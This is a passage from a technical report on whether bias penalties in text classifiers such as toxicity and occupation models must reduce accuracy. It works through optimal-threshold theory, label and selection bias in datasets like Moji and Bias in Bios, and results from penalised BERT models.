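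This also explains the shape of the accuracy-loss curve. Reversing the decision on a text with η = 0.55 adds 0.10 mistakes on average, and reversing it at η = 0.95 adds 0.90. As λ rises, the thresholds move away from 1/2, so the reversals that add the fewest mistakes come first. If many texts have η near 1/2, removing the first part of a gap lowers accuracy very little.

Text classifiers usually don't receive the group as an input, but they can often infer it from the text. Menon and Williamson show that, for demographic parity, each text's threshold then rises with the probability that the text belongs to group 1. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to more than two categories, as in occupation prediction. The classifier corrects each category's probability based on how likely the text is to come from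 each group, then picks the category with the highest corrected score.

A better-designed penalty can't remove the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible rule for yes-or-no decisions, including rules that use group membership. They prove that the whole Pareto frontier consists of group-specific thresholds on the probability, whether the developer changes the data, the training loss or the finished model's outputs.

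### When the positive label is more common in one group

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 comments, with 300 toxic comments in A and 100 in B. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those 400.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 comments, of which 300 in A and 100 in B are toxic. A classifier that labels every comment correctly does not satisfy demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same number in each group. If it flags 200 in each, it misses at least 100 toxic comments in A and wrongly flags at least 100 harmless ones in B. Any other number from 100 to 300 also leads to at least 200 mistakes, and numbers outside that range lead to more. The lowest possible error rate under demographic parity is therefore 200 out of 2,000, or 10%, compared with zero without it.

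Equal opportunity and equalised odds cost nothing here, because a perfect classifier already satisfies both.

Group sizes matter too. If B made up only 10% of the comments, the way to reach demographic parity with the fewest errors would be to leave A's labels unchanged and flag 30% of B. Overall error would be 2%, but all the errors would be in B, where one comment in five would get the wrong label.

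### When one group is harder to classify

Equal opportunity can also reduce accuracy if the classifier is imperfect. In the next example 400 of the 1,000 comments in each group are toxic. The toxic comments in A are unmistakable, and the classifier gets all of them right. In B, even the best possible classifier can only sort comments into three kinds:

| Probability of being toxic | Comments in B | Toxic | Harmless |
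|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the classifier flags only the comments in the first row. It wrongly flags 60 comments and misses 160, so its overall error is 220 out of 2,000, or 11%. The true positive rate is 100% in A and 60% in B.

Flagging the second row too equalises the rates with the least added error. This catches the 160 missed comments but wrongly flags another 240, which raises the error to 15%. Lowering A's rate to 60% instead would leave 160 unmistakably toxic comments unflagged and raise the error to 19%. The formula gives the same answer. A is group 1, and π_1a is 0.2 for both groups. At λ = 0.1, B's threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40, just low enough to include the second row. A's threshold rises to 0.67, but this doesn't change which of A's comments are flagged, because their probabilities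 are all 0 or 1.

Which definition reduces accuracy less depends on the case, and here it is demographic parity. The classifier already flags 400 comments in A and 300 in B, so flagging 100 more from the second row achieves parity and raises the error by only one point.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, study this kind of imbalance in general. They use Chernoff information, which describes how small the best classifier's error can be, to measure how well the features separate positive from negative examples in each group. They prove that if Chernoff information is lower for one group, equalising the groups' false negative rates makes the classifier worse for at least one of them. They attribute the difference to noisier data about the disadvantaged group. For text, a likely example is a dialect that is rare in the pretraining data,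 where joking and hostile messages are harder to tell apart.

### A limit on representations that hide the group

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turn the arithmetic of the first example into a theorem. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |positive rate in group 0 − positive rate in group 1|

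A group's positive rate here is the share of its texts that are truly positive. The classifier can flag a different share only by misclassifying texts, so the difference between the two shares is at most the group's error rate. If the classifier flags the same share of both groups, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their positive rates. With positive rates of 30% and 10%, the error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

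Their second result concerns the representation h:

sum of the two errors ≥ difference in true positive rates − D(h)

D(h) is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the groups are equally common, the best possible adversary guesses the group correctly with probability 1/2 + D(h)/2. With true rates of 30% and 10%, the limit doesn't constrain the errors as long as the best adversary is right at least 60% of the time. If it is right 55% of the time, D(h) is 0.10 and the errors add up to at least 10 points. At 50%, they add up to at least 20. An adversarial penalty that completely hides the group therefore rules out an accurate classifier, no matter what network is used on top of h.

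The limit depends on the best possible adversary. The adversary used in training can miss information that a fresh network finds, as Elazar and Goldberg found, so a penalty that seems to have hidden the group may not have hidden it well enough for the limit to apply. The limit also doesn't apply when the adversary receives the true label, as in Han and colleagues' method, because training then hides the group only among texts with the same label.

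The true rates must come from the data on which the errors are counted. In the Moji training set, 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. On data like that, the error rates of a classifier that satisfied demographic parity would add up to at least 60 points across the two dialects. The Moji test set has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in both dialects, so the minimum there is zero.

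Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. The true rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They increased the weight of an adversarial penalty and kept everything else the same:

| Penalty weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of the two groups' errors (points) | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
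| 0 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

They regard these results as confirming the theory, and error does rise with the penalty. But the theorem doesn't explain the rise. It requires the errors of a classifier with no gap to add up to at least 19.7 points, and the network's errors already added up to 27.5 without the penalty. A network with no gap and the same errors as the baseline would be consistent with the theorem. The increase must have some other cause, such as the effect described in the threshold argument or difficulties in training. Most of the increase was also avoidable. Raising the penalty's weight to 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and added 0.9 points of error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points.

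### Words that carry information about both the group and the label

The theory applies to text because the cues that identify a group often also help to predict the label. In the invented example from the start of this report, 40% of comments that mention a religion are toxic, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose a comment contains an ambiguous phrase that is twice as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whatever the topic. By Bayes' rule, the comment is toxic with probability 57% if it mentions a religion and 33% if it doesn't. The most accurate classifier flags it only if it mentions a religion. A classifier that can't detect whether the comment mentions a religion has to treat both cases alike. The probability of toxicity across the two cases is 46%, so it flags neither, and its error on the religious comments with this phrase rises from 43% to 57%.

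Dialect can work the same way if one dialect has more positive labels in the data, and so can pronouns in biographies if most nurses are women. Topic is especially hard to remove, since whether a comment is abusive may depend largely on whom it is about. This may be partly why Garg and colleagues' model missed more toxic comments after their penalty made identity terms nearly interchangeable.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to derive limits on how much useful information a representation can keep once all information about a concept such as gender or race is removed. It also constructs erasure methods that reach those limits and tests them on data that includes representations from GPT-4. If the concept and the task overlap, even a perfect erasure method has to remove some information useful for the task.

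Experiments on toxicity data are consistent with this. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that reduce bias during training, used BERT to turn the Jigsaw comments into vectors and trained classifiers on them with three bias penalties. Fairer classifiers usually performed worse, as they had on tabular and image data. However, one of the benchmark's fairness measures was the demographic parity gap, for which the theory most clearly predicts a cost if toxicity rates differ between groups. The training curves were also unstable, so the exact size of the performance loss is uncertain.

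### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A developer who knew the ideal trade-off curve could see how much of a measured loss in accuracy was unavoidable. Sharma and colleagues estimate this curve without training any fair classifier. They use only each example's group and its soft label, which is the probability η that its label is positive.

They first set λ to zero, which makes the threshold 1/2 for everyone. An example with probability 0.4 goes unflagged and adds 0.4 expected mistakes. The average of these expected mistakes over all examples is the lowest possible error with no fairness limit. The same probabilities give the expected share of each group that the classifier flags and the expected true positive rates.

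To reduce the gap, they try the λ halfway along its possible range, calculate new thresholds from the formulas, and recalculate the error and the gap. If the gap is still too large, they try a higher λ, and if it has changed sign, they try a lower one, halving the range each time. Each step adds one point to the curve. They calculate the thresholds on one part of the data and the errors and gaps on another, so that chance patterns in the first part don't make the result look too good.

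Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known probabilities, on CIFAR-10H, and on Adult, but not on text. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human judgments of every image, and they used the share of people who chose a label as its probability. Over five runs, the estimated curve varied the least and had lower error than nearly all of the rival methods, including a bias penalty called Fairret. The exception was MIFPO, whose reported errors for demographic parity were even lower. They explain that MIFPO calculates a different lower bound, not the ideal curve.

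They also noticed that many of the rival methods had well above the lowest possible error even without a fairness requirement, and they suggest overfitting as a reason. If so, part of the gap between those methods and the ideal curve is unrelated to fairness.

The mathematical guarantees assume exact probabilities, and Sharma and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work. The problem is serious because noise tends to make the ideal curve look better than it is. Suppose every comment in a dataset has a true probability of 0.5, so no classifier can do better than 50% error. If a model assigns 0.3 to half the comments and 0.7 to the other half, the method estimates the lowest possible error as 30%. Using human votes helps only if each comment has many of them. With three annotators per comment, the estimate would be about 25%, and with fifty about 44%.

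On the Adult dataset, the probabilities came from a simple logistic regression model. The estimated curve was still below the other methods, but this is weak evidence that it was right, since an overly optimistic estimate would also be below them. For a text classifier, a developer would normally have to use the model's own probabilities, and if these were overconfident, the unavoidable error would look too small.

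*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) trains one model that can produce the whole trade-off curve between fairness and accuracy, then puts confidence intervals around the curve to allow for limited data and imperfect training. A developer can then check whether a classifier's trade-off is within the plausible range for that dataset.

### Ideal classifiers and trained ones

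All of these results compare the best possible classifier with the best possible fair classifier, whereas the accuracy cost compares two trained models, neither of which is ideal. In the example with the harder group, the lowest possible error was 11%, or 15% under equal opportunity. A fine-tuned baseline might have an error of 20%, and a penalised model that satisfied equal opportunity might have 18%. The accuracy cost would then be −2 points, which is consistent with the theorems because both models have higher error than their ideal counterparts.

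A network with 110 million weights could easily overfit a few thousand training examples. It may learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity because the name happens to occur in many of the toxic training comments. The pattern may be weaker or absent in new comments. A penalty that stops the model from relying on the name would then prevent some overfitting and improve performance on held-out data.

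The measured drop in accuracy can also be larger than the unavoidable drop. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising smooth substitutes for the error rate and the group gap leads to the best fair classifier only if the task loss and the penalty are matched in a particular way. Otherwise, training can produce the wrong classifier even with unlimited data. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that a loss with the right weights on individual examples is minimised by the best fair classifier, so the problem comes from the choice of loss rather than from training itself.

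In the census experiments of Prost and colleagues, the correlation penalty reduced accuracy by 20 points. At least 18 of those points were avoidable, since the MMD penalty reached an even smaller gap without losing them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a fairness method reduces performance, it is often unclear whether the loss is inherent or an artefact.

Someone who thinks that reducing bias must reduce accuracy can reply that an accuracy gain from a penalty only shows that the baseline was poor, since training without the penalty could in principle have found the same model. If the penalty helps by reducing overfitting, then more data, earlier stopping or an ordinary regulariser that ignores groups might help as much or more, and would still let the model use group cues where they are informative. On this view, the gains should shrink as training data and models improve, and the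 loss of accuracy should reappear once the models trained with and without the penalty are both close to ideal.

The reply is correct but limited, because it changes the comparison. Developers can only choose between models that exist, so a better baseline matters only if someone can find it. Experiments can still test the reply. If a penalised model is more accurate than a carelessly tuned baseline but less accurate than one with equally careful tuning and ordinary regularisation, the gain came from less overfitting. If it is more accurate than both, the penalty has given the model information about which cues are unlikely to be reliable on new texts, which the ordinary methods did not provide.

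## The view that the cost comes from biased labels and skewed test data

The theorems on unavoidable cost treat the distribution of texts and labels as given. In practice, accuracy means agreement with the labels that annotators chose, on the texts that researchers collected. A dataset has label bias if annotators made more mistakes, or different ones, about one group. It has selection bias if the collection method made some combinations of group and label more or less common than they really are. If the test data has either bias, a penalised model can score lower than the baseline even when it is the better model.

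### Toxicity labels and African American English

The best-known label bias in text classification concerns dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in the predictions of classifiers they trained on five sets of annotated tweets.

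Sap and colleagues also found that annotators rated tweets in African American English as less toxic when told about the dialect. The tweets were the same, so the ratings depended on more than their content. A correlation between dialect and ratings wouldn't by itself prove that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets collected in one dialect might have been more abusive.

An invented example shows what this does to measured accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments in some dialect, and annotators have wrongly labelled 100 harmless ones as toxic. The baseline has learned to repeat the annotators' error and flags 80 of these 100. The penalised model flags only 30, but makes 20 more mistakes than the baseline on the other 900.

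| | Baseline's mistakes on the 100 | Penalised model's mistakes on the 100 | Penalised model's extra mistakes elsewhere | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on the annotators' labels | 20 | 70 | 20 | 7 points |
| Scored on correct labels | 80 | 30 | 20 | −3 points |

The predictions are the same in both rows, and only the labels differ.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried correcting the labels in a dataset of 86,000 tweets. The annotators had seen only the text of each tweet, without the author's profile or the conversation. The researchers took training tweets that were written in African American English and labelled toxic, and had GPT-3 rewrite them in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed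 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the corrected labels and compared it with other models, including one trained with an added objective that discourages reliance on dialect and one trained with the original labels on only the hardest-to-learn third of the data. F1 and the false positive rate are averages over three runs. The last two columns come from tweets by users who had reported their race.

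| Training | F1 | False positive rate, African American English (%) | Flagged, African American authors (%) | Flagged, white authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.33 | 16.84 | 12.61 | 7.24 |
| Objective against dialect cues | 92.26 | 16.07 | 12.55 | 7.50 |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.61 | 13.71 | 11.67 | 6.36 |
| Corrected labels | 91.64 | 12.69 | 10.60 | 6.93 |

Correcting the labels reduced both kinds of bias the most, but F1 fell by 0.69 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that this score isn't fully reliable, because the test set still has the original labels and a model can score higher by reproducing their bias. The drop amounts to roughly 60 to 75 extra mistakes on 12,893 test tweets. The researchers changed at least 1.3% of the training labels, and the same share of the test labels would be about 170. The test set therefore probably has enough wrong labels to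 account for the whole drop, but the researchers didn't relabel it, so some of the drop may be real.

The model trained on the hardest third of the data had a lower false positive rate than the ordinary model and a slightly higher F1, even on the biased labels. This complicates the view, since reducing measured bias doesn't always lower the score on biased data. However, the difference in flagging rates between African American and white authors fell only from 5.37 to 5.31 points.

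### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

If the training labels are biased too, the baseline learns the bias, and a penalty might undo some of it. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers give label bias as a reason for building fairer models, but then measure accuracy as if the labels were correct. According to *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023), Wick and colleagues generated data in which the label was independent of the group, added label bias and selection bias, and trained models on the result. When they tested the models on unbiased data, the ones trained with a fairness intervention were more accurate.

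The experiment assumes that the true rate of positive labels is the same in both groups. Under that assumption, a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity, so enforcing parity need not reduce accuracy. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that the method also assumes its unlabelled data is fair. The results show that a fairness intervention can improve true accuracy, but not how often this happens with real data.

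Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on biased training data. They prove that, under certain conditions, the one with the fewest errors on that data is also the classifier with the lowest error on the true distribution.

This example uses the rates from one of their illustrations, with invented counts. A classifier must pick out surgeons from the biographies of 2,700 men and 900 women. Half of each group are surgeons. The best possible classifier labels half of each group as surgeons and is wrong about a third of the time. The collection process then loses two thirds of the female surgeons' biographies at random.

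| Women's biographies | Surgeons, true data | Surgeons, training data | Others, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier predicts "surgeon" | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Best classifier predicts "other" | 150 | 50 | 300 |

In the training data, the best classifier makes 200 mistakes about women (150 in the first row and 50 in the second). Predicting "other" for every woman makes only 150, so ordinary training selects that rule. But on the true data, that rule misclassifies half of the women, compared with a third for the best classifier.

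Equal opportunity rules this out. The best classifier recognises two thirds of the male surgeons and two thirds of the female surgeons in the training data (100 of 150), so it satisfies the constraint. A classifier that recognises no female surgeons would also have to recognise no male ones. That would add 450 mistakes about men to avoid 50 about women, so the best classifier has the lowest error of those that satisfy the constraint.

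Demographic parity fails here because it excludes the best classifier, which predicts "surgeon" for 50% of the men but only 250 of the 600 women left in the training data, or 42%. Favier and colleagues prove a similar result for selection bias in general. Even if the label is truly independent of the group, the fair model can have a demographic parity gap on the biased data, and forcing that gap to zero moves the classifier away from the fair model.

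Blum and Stangl also consider label bias, in which some positive examples from the disadvantaged group have negative labels. They compare the constraints with reweighting, which gives that group's positive examples more weight in training:

| Method | Missing positive examples | Mislabelled positive examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best classifier | Recovers it | Recovers it |
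| Equalised odds | Recovers it | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers it | Recovers it | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equalised odds fails when examples are mislabelled. If a female surgeon is labelled "other", a classifier that correctly recognises her as a surgeon is counted as making a false positive. The best classifier therefore seems to have a higher false positive rate for women. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, so this mislabelling doesn't affect it.

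Equal opportunity succeeds only if the data isn't too noisy and the disadvantaged group isn't too large. For example, it works however strong the bias is if that group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error is below a third. The theorem also depends on these assumptions:

- Only the disadvantaged group's data is biased.
- The best classifier labels the same share of each group positive and has the same error rate for both.
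- Within the disadvantaged group, every positive example is equally likely to be missing or mislabelled.
- There is unlimited data, and training finds the exact classifier with the fewest errors under the constraint.

The equal-rates assumption rules out both causes of unavoidable accuracy loss from the previous section, which are differences between groups in how common the label is and in how hard they are to classify. Blum and Stangl's result is therefore consistent with that section's theorems. The last assumption is also a problem for bias penalties, because they use a smooth substitute for the gap and a λ that may not remove it completely.

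To apply Blum and Stangl's theorem to toxicity, "harmless" has to be the positive label. Their mislabelled examples are favourable cases with unfavourable labels, which corresponds to harmless tweets labelled toxic. The constraint then requires equal false positive rates for toxicity. Equalising the rate at which the model recognises tweets labelled toxic could do harm. Suppose 100 tweets in a dialect are labelled toxic but 30 of them are harmless. A perfect classifier would flag the other 70 and appear to miss 30% of the dialect's toxic tweets. A penalty on differences in that rate between groups would push it to flag the harmless ones.

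Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, recover the true labels in a different way. They assume that the annotators' labels are as close to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, as their amount of bias allows. If so, training on the biased labels with the right weight on each example is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of texts. The method repeatedly trains a classifier, measures its remaining group gap and adjusts the weights. It needs a definition of fairness that the true labels satisfy, so a developer who picks the wrong definition will correct the labels in the wrong direction.

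### Correct labels and less informative texts

Dutta and colleagues also argue that researchers measure accuracy on the wrong data, but they assume that the labels are correct and that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. They prove that a fair classifier with less than the best possible accuracy on the observed data is the most accurate classifier on some other, "ideal" distribution, where both groups are equally easy to classify.

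In their numerical example, the feature is an exam score. In the advantaged group, people with a negative label score 0 on average and people with a positive label score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Every standard deviation is 1, and both labels are equally common. The best cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group, with an error of 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with an error of 6.7%.

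Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 gives both groups the same true positive rate, but it raises that group's false positive rate to 15.9% and its overall error to 9.1%. If people with a negative label in that group had scored 0 on average instead of 1, 2 would have been the most accurate cutoff, with an error of 2.3%. The fair classifier therefore loses no accuracy on this ideal distribution.

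This supports the view less than it seems to. The theorem shows that an ideal distribution exists, but not that it describes the world. Dutta and colleagues note that there can be more than one, and suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data. More importantly, if the labels are correct, the extra errors are real. A classifier used on the existing exam scores would wrongly accept 15.9% of the people in the disadvantaged group who have a negative label, whatever an ideal exam would have shown.

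The argument is more useful as a reason to collect better data. Dutta and colleagues prove that adding a feature makes a group easier to classify if and only if the feature contains information about the label that the existing features lack. For an ambiguous comment, the rest of the conversation might be such a feature.

### The mix of groups and labels in the test set

Selection bias can reverse the sign of the accuracy cost even if every label is correct. Suppose that in 80% of the training tweets the label follows a pattern: tweets in one dialect are happy and tweets in the other are sad. The baseline learns to use dialect as a cue, and a penalty makes the model rely on it less. These are invented accuracies for the two models:

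| | Tweets that follow the pattern | Tweets that break it | Test set with an 80/20 mix | Test set with a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 54% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Penalised model | 80% | 72% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 10 | −18 | 4.4 | −4.0 |

The penalty lowers accuracy by 4.4 points with the 80/20 mix and raises it by 4 points with the 50/50 mix. The models with and without the penalty are equally accurate when about 64% of the test tweets follow the pattern.

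The Moji experiment by Shen and colleagues closely matches this example, with an 80/20 mix in training and a balanced test set. On Moji, the class-by-class penalty raised micro-F1 from 72.09 to 75.03 and cut the gap in true positive rates from 40.21 to 10.83. On Bias in Bios, whose test set is not rebalanced in this way, micro-F1 fell from 82.19 to 81.52 and macro-F1 from 75.95 to 72.07, while the gap narrowed from 16.68 to 12.80.

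The Moji results also allow a rough estimate of how the penalty would affect accuracy on a test set with the same 80/20 mix as the training data. With two categories, micro-F1 is the same as accuracy. If the gap is about the same size for happy and sad tweets, the baseline was right about 92% of the tweets that follow the training pattern and 52% of those that break it, compared with about 80% and 70% for the penalised model. On an 80/20 test set, the baseline would have scored about 84% and the penalised model about 78%. The penalty would therefore have lowered accuracy by about 6 points instead of raising it by 3.

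Balancing the training data worked even better on Moji. Shen and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how common its combination of group and label was, and micro-F1 rose to 76.21, with a gap of 14.70. They conclude that the biased predictions came mainly from the skewed mix of groups and labels in the training data. On Bias in Bios, the same reweighting reduced the gap to 8.58 but lowered micro-F1 by 6 points, to 76.18.

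Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, found the same reversal with a slightly different reweighting method. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.0% on Moji and fell from 82.3% to 79.4% on Bias in Bios. The gap in true positive rates narrowed on both datasets.

But the two datasets differ in more than their test mix. Moji has two categories of equal size, while Bias in Bios has 28 of very different sizes, which can make a penalty reduce accuracy more. Shen and colleagues' other version of the penalty, which compares each group's loss with the average for the whole batch, kept macro-F1 on Bias in Bios at 75.11 and reduced the gap to 12.72. So about 3 of the 3.88 points of macro-F1 lost with the class-by-class penalty were due to its design, not to the test data. The Moji estimate is better evidence for the effect of the test mix, because it compares the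 same two models on two mixes.

### The same models on two sets of labels

The most direct test of the label-bias argument is to train models on biased labels and score their predictions against both biased and less biased ones. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, did this with 856 records about school students. The biased labels are people's guesses about how well each student would do, and the less biased labels are the students' actual results. The researchers trained neural networks on the guesses, using several fairness methods at a range of strengths, and averaged the scores over five seeds, each with a different split of the data.

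Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, as most earlier benchmarks had found, but more accurate on the actual results. The methods that seemed fairest and most accurate on the guesses did worse on the actual results. If this is generally true, a developer who chooses a method by its performance on biased labels can choose the wrong one.

The dataset is small and tabular, so the result may not apply to text classifiers. The guesses also differ from the actual results for reasons other than bias, since predicting how a student will do is hard. The actual results may themselves reflect unequal treatment, so Defrance and colleagues describe them only as less biased. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the measured loss of accuracy can depend on the labels, because it compares the same predictions against both sets of labels.

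For text, Zhou and colleagues did only half of this comparison, since they corrected the training labels but not the test labels. Repeating the comparison with toxicity data would require a second set of labels for the test comments, for example from speakers of the dialect.

### Which labels and which mix to trust

School results eventually become known, but no later outcome shows whether a comment is toxic. A second set of labels would also be judgments, and someone who disagreed with the new annotators could call those labels biased. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting speakers of African American English or experts on it. This is reasonable because they are more likely to understand what a tweet means, but they may still disagree about whether it is offensive.

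Developers can't avoid the problem by working out the true labels from the biased ones. Favier and colleagues prove that many different biasing processes can produce the same dataset, so the data alone doesn't show which correction is right, though it can sometimes rule out an explanation. In one of their toy datasets, 71% of the men and 27% of the women have the positive label. Suppose the true rates are equal and annotators mislabelled people at random within each group. Among the men, everyone with a PhD has the positive label and everyone with only a bachelor's degree has the negative one, so random mislabelling can't have affected the men's labels, and their true rate must be about 71%. The same reasoning gives a true rate between 27% and 41% for the women. The rates can't be equal, so this kind of label bias doesn't explain the data.

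Real annotators also don't make mistakes at random. They are probably more likely to mislabel a harmless tweet if it contains swearing or a reclaimed slur. Blum and Stangl's theorem requires every harmless tweet in the dialect to have the same chance of a wrong label. If the errors are concentrated in tweets with certain words, the harmless tweets that remain correctly labelled are easier to classify than average, and equalising false positive rates on them no longer guarantees the best classifier.

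Advocates of penalties also can't assume that a balanced test set is the right one. Shen and colleagues' balanced Moji test set measures how well a model recognises sentiment when dialect gives no clue to it, but a company that wants to minimise errors needs to know the mix of dialect and sentiment in the tweets it will classify. By the rough estimate above, the penalty on Moji improves accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of those tweets follow the training pattern. Researchers created both the 80/20 mix and the balanced one, so neither is evidence of the mix on Twitter.

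Developers could also use label bias to excuse any loss of accuracy. They can check this explanation without relabelling a whole test set. The difference in accuracy between two models depends only on the texts they classify differently, because on all the others they are both right or both wrong. Experts could relabel a random sample of these texts without knowing which model made which prediction. If the penalised model is right more often under the new labels, the measured loss of accuracy came from the old labels.

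## The view that moderate penalties cost little or nothing

Some penalised classifiers match their baselines' accuracy on test sets that keep the original labels and mix of groups. If that result is typical, a developer who keeps λ moderate can reduce bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and doesn't need to argue that the test labels are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from fully fine-tuned encoders.

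### Hate speech classifiers based on BERT

Kennedy and colleagues tested their word-importance penalty on posts from the social network Gab and on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They trained each version ten times. To measure bias, they ran the classifiers on New York Times articles containing group names (12,500 for the Gab models and 5,000 for the Stormfront models). They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. This measures oversensitivity to group names in general, not differences between groups.

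| Training | F1, Gab | News articles flagged, Gab models | F1, Stormfront | News articles flagged, Stormfront models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.91 | 22.2% | 55.44 | 7.7% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 69.52 | 16.8% | 55.55 | 6.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 66.67 | 9.9% | 54.97 | 4.6% |
| Simpler penalty, λ = 0.1 | 64.14 | 10.6% | 53.82 | 4.6% |
| Group names deleted | 63.44 | 10.2% | 54.60 | 7.5% |

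At λ = 0.1, F1 rose slightly on both datasets. At λ = 1, the penalty more than halved the Gab models' false positives and lowered their F1 by 1.2 points. The Gab baseline's F1 had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs, so neither change in F1 is large.

The simpler penalty blanks out a group name without averaging over different neighbouring words. It also penalizes what the name contributes in combination with its context. On Gab, it lowered F1 by 3.8 points and produced about as many false positives as the full penalty at λ = 1. Deleting the names, which changes the data rather than adding a penalty, lowered F1 by 4.5 points.

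Part of the gain on Gab may come from how Kennedy and colleagues built the test set. They sampled it by target group, and 23% of its posts are hateful, compared with 8% of the training posts. This difference puts a model that has learned patterns specific to the training mix at a disadvantage. On the Stormfront sentences, which they split at random, the mild penalty changed F1 by only 0.1 points.

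Attanasio and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT ten times per version, using a penalty on narrowly focused attention. On 1,000 English test tweets about women, weighted F1 (the average over classes, weighted by class size) rose from 69.6 to 70.9. They measured bias by the AUC on made-up sentences about women, where higher means less bias, and it rose from 71.0 to 80.1. This is probably the best single result for the view, since bias fell considerably and the task score did not fall.

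Their other two datasets are less convincing. On Italian tweets, F1 rose from 81.6 to 83.3, but the AUC on the made-up sentences only went from 47.3 to 48.6. Random scores would give an AUC of 50, so neither model could separate hateful from harmless sentences there. On a third dataset, weighted F1 rose from 64.7 to 83.1, but 88% of those tweets are hateful, and a program that labels everything hateful would score about 82. The AUC improved from 69.4 to 74.3, so the penalty may have reduced bias without making the classifier much more useful.

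The same researchers ran Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on the English tweets and got a very different result from the original one. F1 fell from 69.6 to 57.4. Unstable training is a more likely explanation than a misogyny classifier's need for the words "woman" and "women". They found that the penalty was much more sensitive to random initialisation than their own, and F1 was even lower, at 51.1, when they took those two words off the list.

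### Biographies, dialects and court cases

Iskander and colleagues tested their penalty based on descriptions of groups with two encoders, BERT and the newer DeBERTa-V3, and two tasks. The sentiment task uses tweets in African American and Standard American English. Each figure is an average over five seeds:

| Encoder and task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | True positive rate gap before | Gap after |
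|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, occupation | 83.4 | 82.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| DeBERTa, occupation | 83.4 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| BERT, sentiment | 79.2 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| DeBERTa, sentiment | 78.4 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 26.2 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2 points in every case and removed only 11% to 16% of the gap. Whether that loss counts as "little" depends on how the classifier is used.

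These accuracy losses are small partly because of how the penalty strength was chosen. Iskander and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 100 and picked the strongest that kept at least 97% of the baseline's accuracy. For BERT on sentiment, that minimum was about 76.8%, and the penalised model scored 77.2%. The accuracy figures therefore can't show that the penalty barely reduces accuracy, because any setting that lost more than 3% of the baseline's accuracy was excluded. The gap figures are more informative, since they show how much bias the penalty removed within that limit.

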